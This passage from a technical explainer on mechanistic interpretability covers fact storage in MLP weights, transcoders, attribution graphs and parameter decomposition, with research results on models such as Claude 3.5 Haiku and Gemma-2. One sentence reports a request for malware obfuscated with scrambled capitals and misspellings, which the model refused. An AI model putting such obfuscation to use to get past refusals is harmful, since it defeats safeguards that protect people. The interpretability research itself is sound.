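The denominator $m\,d$ is the number of weights in the matrix, so for a given level of noise, the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of weights.

The matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ in the example model has $3{,}072 \times 768 \approx 2.36$ million weights. With 40,000 facts, the noise is 0.13, and the right answer outscores all 50,000 alternatives except in about one case in 700. With 100,000 facts, the noise is 0.21, and more than a quarter of the answers are wrong. The matrix can hold many more facts than the 3,072 dimensions of its keys because the right answer only has to rank first. If it had to reproduce arbitrary value vectors exactly, it could store only one fact per dimension.

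We can also express capacity in bits per weight. Choosing one of 50,000 equally likely answers takes $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits. Storing 40,000 facts therefore uses about 0.26 bits per weight, and errors become common near 0.7. These figures describe one simple way of filling a matrix and are not an upper limit for trained models. They also leave out $W_{\text{in}}$, which must produce the keys.

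Real keys are also not random. If two athletes have keys with a dot product of 0.9 but play different sports, looking up one athlete gives the other's sport a logit of 0.9, compared with 1 for the correct sport. Even a memory with plenty of spare capacity can confuse similar subjects unless training separates their keys or compensates for the overlap.

### How recall develops during training

A model's recall circuit forms through a long reorganisation during training. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed ten types of fact through 40 training snapshots of OLMo-7B and the finished model. Accuracy first reached 80% after about 104 billion tokens for facts whose answer is a place, and after about 293 billion for facts whose answer is a person's name. From about 272 billion tokens on, the right name was among the top ten candidates much more often than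 it was ranked first, so the model had often narrowed the choice but not yet picked the right name. The researchers suggest that names are harder because the training data contain many more prominent people than places.

They also traced which components contributed to each prediction. The number of active attention heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Early in training, most active heads contributed to almost any token, and heads that contributed only to particular answers became common later. These specialised heads changed most. The set in the last intermediate snapshot had an overlap of only 0.2 with the set in the finished model, where 1 means identical. But that snapshot came after about 838 billion of 2.7 trillion tokens, so the comparison spans more than two thirds of training. MLP layers kept their roles more consistently. The tracing method follows contributions backwards from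 the output without removing components, so it can't show that the model needed each head.

### Short and long answers

A model that can recall a fact does not always do so. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models of up to 12 billion parameters on 3,000 questions. Each question was asked once on its own, for a short answer, and once in a group of five on the same topic, for a long one. For about a quarter of the questions, only one of the two answers was right, usually the short one. In these cases the model can produce the fact, so missing knowledge can't fully explain the error.

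In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51% for the first question in a group to 30% for the fifth. Accuracy was 57% after four correct answers and 24% after three wrong ones. An early mistake might cause later ones, but topics also differ in difficulty, and a model will make a run of errors on a topic it has learned little about even if no error influences the next.

ul Islam and colleagues then compared the components behind short and long answers in four small Qwen models. They set each attention head and MLP layer to zero in turn, ranked them by their effect on the answer's logit, and took the smallest set of top-ranked components that kept 90% of it. When both answers were right, the sets had an average overlap of 0.32, compared with 0.27 when only one was right. A classifier that used six such similarity measures could tell the two cases apart about 76% of the time, where guessing would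 give 50%. The most useful measure was how similarly the two runs ranked the attention heads.

This fits the stages of recall. The athlete experiments suggest that the lookup depends mainly on the name and hardly on the surrounding text, so a longer question is more likely to disturb the later steps, in which attention heads carry the relation and extract the attribute. But the difference in overlap is small, and part of it may arise because right and wrong answers consist of different tokens. A direct test would be to patch activations from the run on the short question into the run on the long one and check at which stage the right answer returns.

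## Tracing a computation through learned features

As the athlete lookup showed, superposition makes single neurons poor units for tracing an answer through the MLP layers. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Neurons are also often slightly active, so it is hard to tell which ones matter on a given prompt. An analyst therefore needs better units to find where a wrong answer arose.

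### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Suppose three concepts share two neurons. Concept A produces the activations $(1, 0)$, concept B produces $(0, 1)$ and concept C produces $(0.6, 0.8)$. The activations $(3, 4)$ could come from A and B together or from C alone, since they are 5 times C's pattern. Reading the neurons one at a time suggests A and B, but C alone is a simpler description.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such patterns from a large collection of activation vectors. For a vector $h$, it computes

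$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $f$ is a function such as ReLU that returns no negative numbers. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. The vector $z$ is often at least 32 times as long as $h$, but most of its entries are zero. Training minimises

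$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises active features. If the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ have length 1, the second term is $7\lambda$ when $(3, 4)$ is described with A and B, but $5\lambda$ when it is described with C, so training favours C.

An SAE describes a vector, but not how an MLP layer produced it. An analyst would still have to trace an influence through the layer's neurons and their nonlinearity. A transcoder uses the same equations as an SAE but is trained to predict the MLP layer's output from its input $x$, so the first term of the loss becomes $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert^2$. Its features can then replace the neurons in the analysis. If a feature writes along $d$ and a later one reads along $f$, the earlier feature adds its activation times $f \cdot d$ to the later one's input.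 This dot product, called a virtual weight, is the same for every prompt. It is less clear whether transcoders also give more accurate descriptions than SAEs, because published comparisons rank the two differently, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

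$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^k$$

JumpReLU returns its input if this exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. With $y^\ell$ for the true MLP output, the loss is

$$L = \sum_\ell \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

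Here $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ is the concatenation of all of a feature's output vectors. The penalty includes this vector's length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making activations tiny and output vectors long. Since $\tanh$ levels off at 1, a very active feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the total is close to a count of active features.

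Features in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can write to many layers, which shortens the chains an analyst has to read. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven features that stood for Copenhagen, each activating the next. The CLT merged them into features in layer 1, and the average path from input to output shrank from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Merging can also hide real steps. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other, but the CLT's graph does not show this.

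Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The research model's largest CLT had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. Haiku's largest had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

### Building an attribution graph

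The simplest use of a CLT is to run the model with the CLT in place of its MLP layers. For the 18-layer model, this replacement model chose the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test left out easy cases, since it used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Errors accumulate from layer to layer, so the replacement model is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it separately for each prompt:

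1. Run the original model and record its attention weights, normalisation scales, residual vectors and MLP outputs.
2. Compute the feature activations from the recorded vectors. At each layer and position, add the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction as a constant, the error node.
3. Hold the attention weights and normalisation scales at their recorded values.
4. Draw a node for each active feature at each position, each token embedding, each error and the most likely output tokens.
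5. Compute the direct effect of every node on every later one. These effects are the edges of the graph.
6. Remove the nodes and edges that matter little for the output.
7. Group features with the same role, and test the resulting account by changing those features in the original model.

After the third step, the corrected model gives exactly the same logits as the original. The error nodes supply whatever the CLT misses, so this match is not evidence for the features.

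Holding attention and normalisation fixed makes everything between two features linear. Let $a_s$ be the activation of a source feature, $d_s^\ell$ the vector it writes to layer $\ell$, and $f_t$ the vector along which the target feature reads the stream. The edge between them is

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} f_t^T\, J_\ell\, d_s^\ell$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ adds up all routes from the source's position after layer $\ell$ to the target's position. A step through a head multiplies the vector by $A_{ij} W_{OV}$, and a step along the residual stream leaves it unchanged, as in the path expansion of an attention-only model. The values of the edges into a feature sum to the feature's input before the threshold is applied.

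Suppose a feature for Texas has a threshold of 1. It receives 1.2 from a feature at " Dallas", 0.5 from one at " state" and 0.3 from error nodes, so its activation is 2. Without the Dallas feature, the input would be 0.8 and the Texas feature would switch off. The 0.3 from error nodes has no explanation in the graph.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $P$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on each other node over paths of any length is

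$$B = P + P^2 + P^3 + \dots = (I - P)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This leaves roughly 10% of the nodes and about 0.2% of the edges. People still have to group and label the remaining features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate the grouping.

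### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its introductory prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with " Austin". The model could reach this answer by first identifying the state, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of " Austin". A shortcut also runs from the Dallas features towards " Austin" without passing through the Texas features.

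To test this account, the researchers set groups of features to negative multiples of their original activations:

- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features. The model named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left Texas largely unchanged.
- With "say a capital" suppressed, the model's completions were no longer capitals.

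In the most specific test, the researchers replaced the intermediate step. They took the California features from the graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features, the model answered " Sacramento".

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, repeated the experiment on Gemma-2 2B, an open model. They multiplied the Texas activations by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original activations. The probability of " Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and " Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 0.303. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports similar results for Llama 3.1 8B without any learned features. It describes small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and steering these neurons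 changed the answer.

Such a graph separates the steps behind an answer, which helps an analyst find where an error arose. If a model named the wrong capital, the graph could show whether it had identified the wrong state or recalled the wrong capital for the right state. Researchers can also suppress a step to see what kind of mistake its failure would cause. Given "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the size of the sum along one path and works out its last digit along another. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still correct because the path for size was mostly intact.

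The 18-layer model used the same parallel structure to recall a single fact. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a path from "plays" and "sport" raised the logits of several sports, and a path from the name raised the logit of " basketball". Suppressing either path strongly affected the logit of " basketball" but had less effect on the other path. This agrees with Chughtai and colleagues' finding that separate contributions from the subject and the relation add up to the answer.

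### How much a graph explains

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as successes that capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their estimate of a quarter is subjective, but other measurements suggest why many graphs fail.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features and tokens instead of errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the tokens. If every node in a chain of four steps gets 10% of its input from errors, completeness is 0.9, but the replacement score is $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. On one prompt from a patent text, the CLT scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Per-layer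 transcoders scored almost the same for completeness, 0.78, but only 0.37 for replacement.

Error nodes dominate on unusual text. When someone used a scrambled mixture of capitals and misspellings to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal back to those words. The same problem could prevent an analyst from tracing a hallucination that begins with a name or phrase the CLT represents badly.

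The graph may also describe steps that the original model does not take. Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the effect on later features with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72. When they made the same changes to the original model and the local replacement model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged over further layers, especially in size. Predictions are therefore more reliable for nearby features than for long chains.

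The interventions provide less independent support for the graph than they may seem to. The researchers usually hold MLP outputs at altered values up to a chosen layer, with the attention weights still fixed. The direct effect of one feature on another before that layer must then match the graph, because both follow from the same fixed weights. Only effects after that layer, such as the change from " Austin" to " Sacramento", could have contradicted the graph. The researchers often had to push features far beyond their normal range, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

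Finally, the graphs include only active features, but an answer may depend on a feature that other features have switched off. For example, known names suppress "can't answer" features. To include an inactive feature, an analyst has to suspect its role or compare prompts on which its activity differs.

### Neurons reconsidered

Training a CLT takes considerable effort. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, both kinds of transcoder did substantially better on every measure than neurons with weak activations set to zero. The more recent *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* questions how much CLTs gain over neurons. It argues that comparisons between neurons and SAEs had often used the wrong vector, the MLP layer's output, which has no privileged basis, instead of the activations inside the layer, which have one. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching to the activations made circuits for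 subject-verb agreement about 100 times smaller. With a better attribution method, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, making the circuit about as sparse as one built from SAE features. The test sentences were simple, so the result may not hold for harder tasks.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. They searched 13 open transcoders for features whose input and output directions both nearly matched those of one neuron. Such features were a minority of each dictionary but accounted for about half of all feature activations in late layers. They also reappeared when a transcoder was retrained from a different random start, whereas other features varied more.

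They also tested keeping only a layer's strongest neurons and training a single linear map to correct the output. The resulting model reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately than a model with transcoders, but its predictions were closer to the original model's. Part of what a transcoder learns may therefore improve its reconstruction without mattering for the model's behaviour.

Transcoders kept some advantages over neurons. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. The feature responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features at their strongest activations but less so at weaker ones. Transcoders therefore have the clearest advantage for weak activations, very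 specific concepts and early layers, where few transcoder features match a neuron.

### Why a head attended where it did

The largest gap in these graphs, whether they use neurons or transcoders, is that they don't show how the QK circuits determine where heads attend. The attention weights are held fixed, so a graph includes only what the OV circuits carry between positions. For example, one prompt mentions an "Aunt Sally" in its first sentence and breaks off after the word "Aunt" in its second. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds " Sally", and the graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to this output. The graph does not show why any head attended to "Sally", which is the key step in induction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that analysts could already explain this step in two-layer models.

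In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. They trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each residual vector is a sum of features, a bias and an error:

$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

The attention score multiplies two such vectors, so it expands into one term for each pair of features:

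$$x_{\text{query}}^T\, W_{QK}\, x_{\text{key}} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a'_j\, (v_i^T\, W_{QK}\, v_j) + \text{terms with } b \text{ or } \varepsilon$$

Here $a_i$ are the activations at the position that attends and $a'_j$ those at the position it may attend to. The terms are called QK attributions. One of the researchers' examples was a version of the prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue" in the first sentence and "Aunt Mary" at the end, which the model completes with " Sue". The table shows how a score between the last "Mary" and "Sue" might break down. The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows what the researchers describe:

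| At "Mary" (query) | "Token after 'Mary'" at "Sue" | "Name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sue" | "Any name" at "Sue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Bias | 0.0 | −0.2 | 1.0 |

If the "Mary" feature has activation 2, the "token after 'Mary'" feature has activation 4, and $v_i^T W_{QK} v_j$ is 0.5 after scaling, the pair contributes $2 \cdot 4 \cdot 0.5 = 4$ to the score. The total score, leaving out errors, is 8. Most of it comes from two separate matches, one for the preceding word and one for the kind of name. The bias adds a general tendency to attend to names.

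An analyst also needs to know which heads to examine. In a transcoder graph, an edge may span many layers and combine an enormous number of routes. With 12 heads per layer, a route through ten layers can use any head or none at each layer, which gives $13^{10}$, or about 138 billion, possibilities. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by drawing edges only between SAE features in adjacent layers, so that a route passes through at most one head. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, the contribution of head $h$ to the edge, its head loading, is

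$$a_s\, a_t\, (v_t^T\, W_{OV}^h\, v_s)\, A^h_{ts}$$

where $A^h_{ts}$ is the attention from the target's position to the source's. Suppose the activations are 3 and 2. A head with an OV product of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.8 has a loading of 2.4. Another with an OV product of 0.6 but an attention weight of 0.05 has a loading of only 0.18, so the analyst would examine the first head's QK attributions. The drawback is that SAE features do not bridge the MLP layers as transcoders do. Effects through an MLP layer are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the prompt under study.

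### Induction, multiple choice and checking a statement

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" to the output responded partly to any name and partly to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name at "Sally", but only in the input to these heads' QK circuits. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other typical names for aunts.

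The heads that had earlier recorded "Aunt" at the position of "Sally" worked differently from an idealised previous-token head. Their scores came mostly from a match between features for first names and features for titles before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." The researchers ignored the effect of position on these scores, so position may also have contributed.

Another prompt was a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The original graph showed only that the model answered "B" because it had attended to "B". QK attributions showed that the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the text of the right option. A bias made the heads attend to correct answers in general, and signs of a multiple-choice question strengthened this tendency. The researchers tested this account by weakening the "correct answer" features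 on option B and injecting them into A or C, and they report that the results supported it. They could not trace how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other positions.

The most surprising case was the question "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" The model answers "Yes", and "No" if the question has "red" instead. One might expect it to recall the colour of bananas and compare this with the colour in the question. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence of that. Instead, two sets of heads compared the words directly:

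| | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of "yellow" with "banana" on the score | Raises it | Lowers it |
| Effect of "red" with "banana" on the score | Lowers it | Raises it |
| What they write after attending to "banana" | "Plausible properties of things" | "Discordant statements" |
| Answer they support | "Yes" | "No" |

The QK circuit thus performs the check, and the OV circuit outputs the result. To test this on the "yellow" question, the researchers strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" feature in the query input of both sets of heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either type was also enough to reverse an answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than changing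 "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

The same heads distinguished "18+5=23?" from "18+6=23?". Here too, the researchers saw no clear sign that the model first worked out the sum. A feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5 matched "5" but not "6". If this holds more widely, a model may check a statement with different components from those it would use to produce the answer, so it could recognise an error that it would still make itself. But the evidence covers only two kinds of statement in one model, and the researchers call their conclusion preliminary.

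QK attributions explain a score but not the resulting attention weight, which also depends on the scores of other positions. If the highest-scoring other position had a score of 5, "Sue" would get 95% of the attention between the two. If that score were 9, "Sue" would get 27%, even though every entry in the table for "Sue" would be the same. An analyst can compute the tables for other positions, but the method does not automatically identify which positions matter. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* addresses this by tracing the attention weight itself, and it works on the original model without learned features.

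### One role, many heads

In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, the researchers had to intervene on about 3 to 10% of the model's heads. They suspect self-repair is why they needed so many, because fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention of all the other heads. Even so, no single head was responsible for induction on this prompt. The heads' labels apply only to this prompt, since the same heads may do other things on other prompts.

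This suggests that attention heads, like neurons, may be the wrong units of analysis. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested this idea on an 18-layer model with what they call multitoken transcoders. Each feature detects something at one position and moves it to others, using its own weighted combination of the attention patterns of a layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, they needed two to four times as many active features to predict the layer's output equally well. The restricted features also linked seemingly unrelated tokens more often.

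Roles may extend across layers too. Jermyn and colleagues trained one SAE on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together, and it needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error. They caution that all these results are preliminary, but the results matter for tracing errors because ablating a single head removes only part of a role that several heads share.

Multitoken transcoders take their attention patterns from the original heads, so they don't explain those patterns. Replacing the QK circuit has proved harder. Jermyn and colleagues first trained a layer with many simple heads to imitate an attention layer. Some of its heads were interpretable, but the team couldn't solve the training problems. They then tried to rebuild a head's attention pattern from matched pairs of features, one for the query and one for the key. However many pairs they allowed,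 around a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, which wasn't accurate enough.

The OpenMOSS group at Fudan University has gone further with low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), which represents an attention layer as many units, only a few of which are active at a time. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the group combines Lorsa with transcoders in "complete replacement models". Graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B contain nodes for both Lorsa units and transcoder features, and list the pairs of features that made each Lorsa unit attend from one position to another.

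### Open tools and later tests

Since 2025, researchers outside Anthropic have been able to build these graphs. The circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, and people can use it without programming on Neuronpedia, a public website. The library's developers reproduced the Dallas case and a finding about languages. Gemma-2 2B normally continues "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" in Spanish, but it switched to English when they suppressed the features for Spanish text. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training CLTs, which circuit-tracer does not include.

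*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to models that take images as input, and *DifFRACT* (2026) extends it to image generators.

Better training has so far brought modest gains. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets a CLT distribute a fixed number of active features across layers differently for each token, instead of giving every layer the same number. With 360 active features per token, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008, averaged over 100 prompts. A higher score means less of the graph comes from error nodes, but it doesn't show that the remaining features match the original model's own steps. This is one reason some researchers decompose the weights instead.

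## Decomposing the weights themselves

A transcoder has many more units than the MLP layer it replaces, and often a different nonlinearity, so it can compute things that the layer cannot. The two may produce similar outputs on the training texts in different ways, in which case an explanation of the transcoder may fail on new kinds of text. Even with an accurate explanation, an engineer has no direct way to tell which of the model's weights to change. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) raise these objections in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* and decompose the weights instead of the activations. The work comes from the interpretability company Goodfire and the research programme MATS.

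### Rank-one pieces

Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, called parameter subcomponents, and a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^T + \Delta$$

Each piece reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. Training keeps the remainder $\Delta$ small.

The singular value decomposition also gives a sum of rank-one pieces, but they have to be perpendicular, there can't be more of them than the rank of the matrix, and they depend on that matrix alone. Parameter decomposition allows more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, and chooses them by their effect on the model's output. This matters when the model uses superposition. Suppose a layer stores three features in two dimensions, 120° apart, and a ReLU follows the matrix

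$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -0.5 & 0.87 \\ -0.5 & -0.87 \end{pmatrix}$$

When only the first feature is active, the input is $(1, 0)$, the matrix gives $(1, -0.5, -0.5)$, and the ReLU turns this into $(1, 0, 0)$. If each row counts as a piece, only the first piece matters here, because weakening or removing the others leaves their outputs at or below zero and the result after the ReLU stays the same. The singular value decomposition yields only two pieces, for example the two columns. The second feature, with input $(-0.5, 0.87)$, needs both columns, because removing either changes the result. Splitting the matrix into its three rows describes each feature with a single piece, but uses more pieces than the matrix's rank of 2.

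### Finding the pieces an input needs

To estimate which pieces matter, the researchers train a separate transformer that reads the model's activations. For every piece at every token, it produces a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1, the causal importance. A value of 1 means that the model needs the piece there, and 0 means that removing it should make no difference. The researchers test these estimates by multiplying each piece by a mask

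$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

A piece with importance 1 always has strength 1, while one with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. The remainder $\Delta$ always has importance 0. Ideally, the model's output stays the same for every choice of the numbers $r_c$.

A useless decomposition can pass the much easier test of removing all the unimportant pieces at once and checking the output. For example, a decomposition could have a separate component for every training text, built to reproduce the model's output on that text and marked as important nowhere else. Keeping only the important component would give perfect results, but the components would form a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. The stricter test rules this out because leaving some of the other components switched on would ruin the output. It also marks pieces that cancel each other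 as important. If one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the logit.

There are far too many combinations to try, so *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) drew the $r_c$ at random. This method replaced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which took too much computation and was sensitive to its training settings. But random draws rarely hit the worst combinations. In language models, the researchers found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal made the predictions worse than random ones. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore adds an optimiser that adjusts the $r_c$ to change the output as much as possible. The pieces and the importance estimates are trained to withstand it.

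An adversary with complete freedom would be too strict. Suppose 10,000 inactive pieces each add 0.001 to some reading, with random signs. Together they typically add about 0.1, but an adversary that removes only the negative ones leaves a total of about 5. Harmless interference would then make every piece look important. When testing a finished decomposition, the researchers therefore make the adversary use the same $r_c$ for all texts in a batch, so that it has to find systematic faults.

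The full loss has five terms:

| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Change in the output under the most damaging masks found | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Change in the output under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance | Number of pieces needed per token | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Pieces needed on many tokens | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | Average squared entry of $\Delta$ | 10,000,000 |

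The reconstruction terms use the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a batch has $N$ token positions and $s_c = \sum_t g_{t,c}^{\,p}$ adds up a piece's importance over them, the importance and frequency terms are

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_c s_c \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{N} \sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c)$$

The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings $s_c$ closer to a count of the tokens that need the piece. The frequency term discourages pieces that do several unrelated jobs. Suppose one piece does two jobs, each on a separate set of 100 tokens. Splitting it in two leaves the sum of the $s_c$ at 200, so the importance term doesn't change. But the frequency sum falls from $200 \log_2 201 \approx 1{,}530$ to $2 \cdot 100 \log_2 101 \approx 1{,}332$.

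### How well the pieces reproduce a model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on general text. They decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the embedding or unembedding. Of the 38,912 pieces available, training used about 10,000, and an average of 205 were important at each token.

The next table compares the decomposed model's loss with that of the original. The last column gives the share of its training after which the original had reached the same loss:

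| Pieces kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, others at random strength | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after an eighth of its training. So although 2.94 is numerically close to 2.71, the pieces marked as important leave out much of what the model learned later.

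When the researchers replaced all four MLP layers at once, VPD did less damage to the model's performance than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders with a similar number of active units. But VPD trains on the model's final output, whereas transcoders usually train on the output of each layer. When the researchers trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD's advantage disappeared, and the best transcoders did better than VPD.

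However, the performance of those transcoders depended heavily on their training conditions. Some had been trained with the original model's residual stream as input. When tested with that same input, the best of them raised the loss by only 0.18, but when each transcoder received a stream containing the errors of earlier ones, the loss rose by roughly 2.9 to 3.5. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in both tests and when only one layer was replaced. This supports the objection that a substitute can match a model's output without matching its mechanism, at least for transcoders trained in this way.

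VPD also avoided feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one general feature into several narrow ones. When the number of available pieces ranged from half to four times the original, VPD always used about 6,500 to 7,000 of them, by a stricter count than the one above. In a per-layer transcoder with 4,000 features per layer, 57% of the features in use had more than one close match in a version with 32,000 per layer. The same comparison between the smallest and largest VPD runs gave 2.7%.

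But the decomposition isn't unique. When the researchers repeated VPD from different random starts, the closest matches between the pieces' $u$ or $v$ vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, analysts face the same difficulty as with small logic circuits, where many explanations passed the same test.

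### Attention roles across heads

VPD can also decompose attention layers. The query matrices of all heads in a layer form one large matrix, so a single piece can act in several heads at once. For a query piece $c$ and a key piece $c'$, the contribution to one head's raw score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$(v_c \cdot x_i)\,\left(u_c^T R_{j-i}\, u_{c'}\right)(v_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

where $u_c$ and $u_{c'}$ are the parts that belong to that head and $R_{j-i}$ is the rotation from the position embeddings. Adding up all pairs gives the score, apart from the remainder. QK attributions split a score in a similar way, but between learned features instead of pieces of the weights.

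In the second layer, one head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several others also attend to it. One query piece and one key piece, both important on more than 96% of tokens, account for most of this behaviour. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query piece had no visible effect on that attention. The heads' OV circuits seem to read from mostly separate subspaces, so they may carry different information from the same token, although Bushnaq and colleagues call this evidence weak.

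The same query piece also interacts with a key piece for punctuation and line breaks, so different heads attend to the last such boundary at different distances. Ablating one of these heads can therefore disturb both roles.

Another pair of pieces links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it", but often attends to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence. An analyst can trace this faulty attention match to particular pieces of the weights, though the researchers didn't measure whether it leads to wrong predictions.

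### Pronouns and brackets

Bushnaq and colleagues then built attribution graphs with pieces as nodes. After "The princess lost", the model gives " her" a probability of 0.586. The graph contains 150 pieces, and its two strongest routes are easy to follow:

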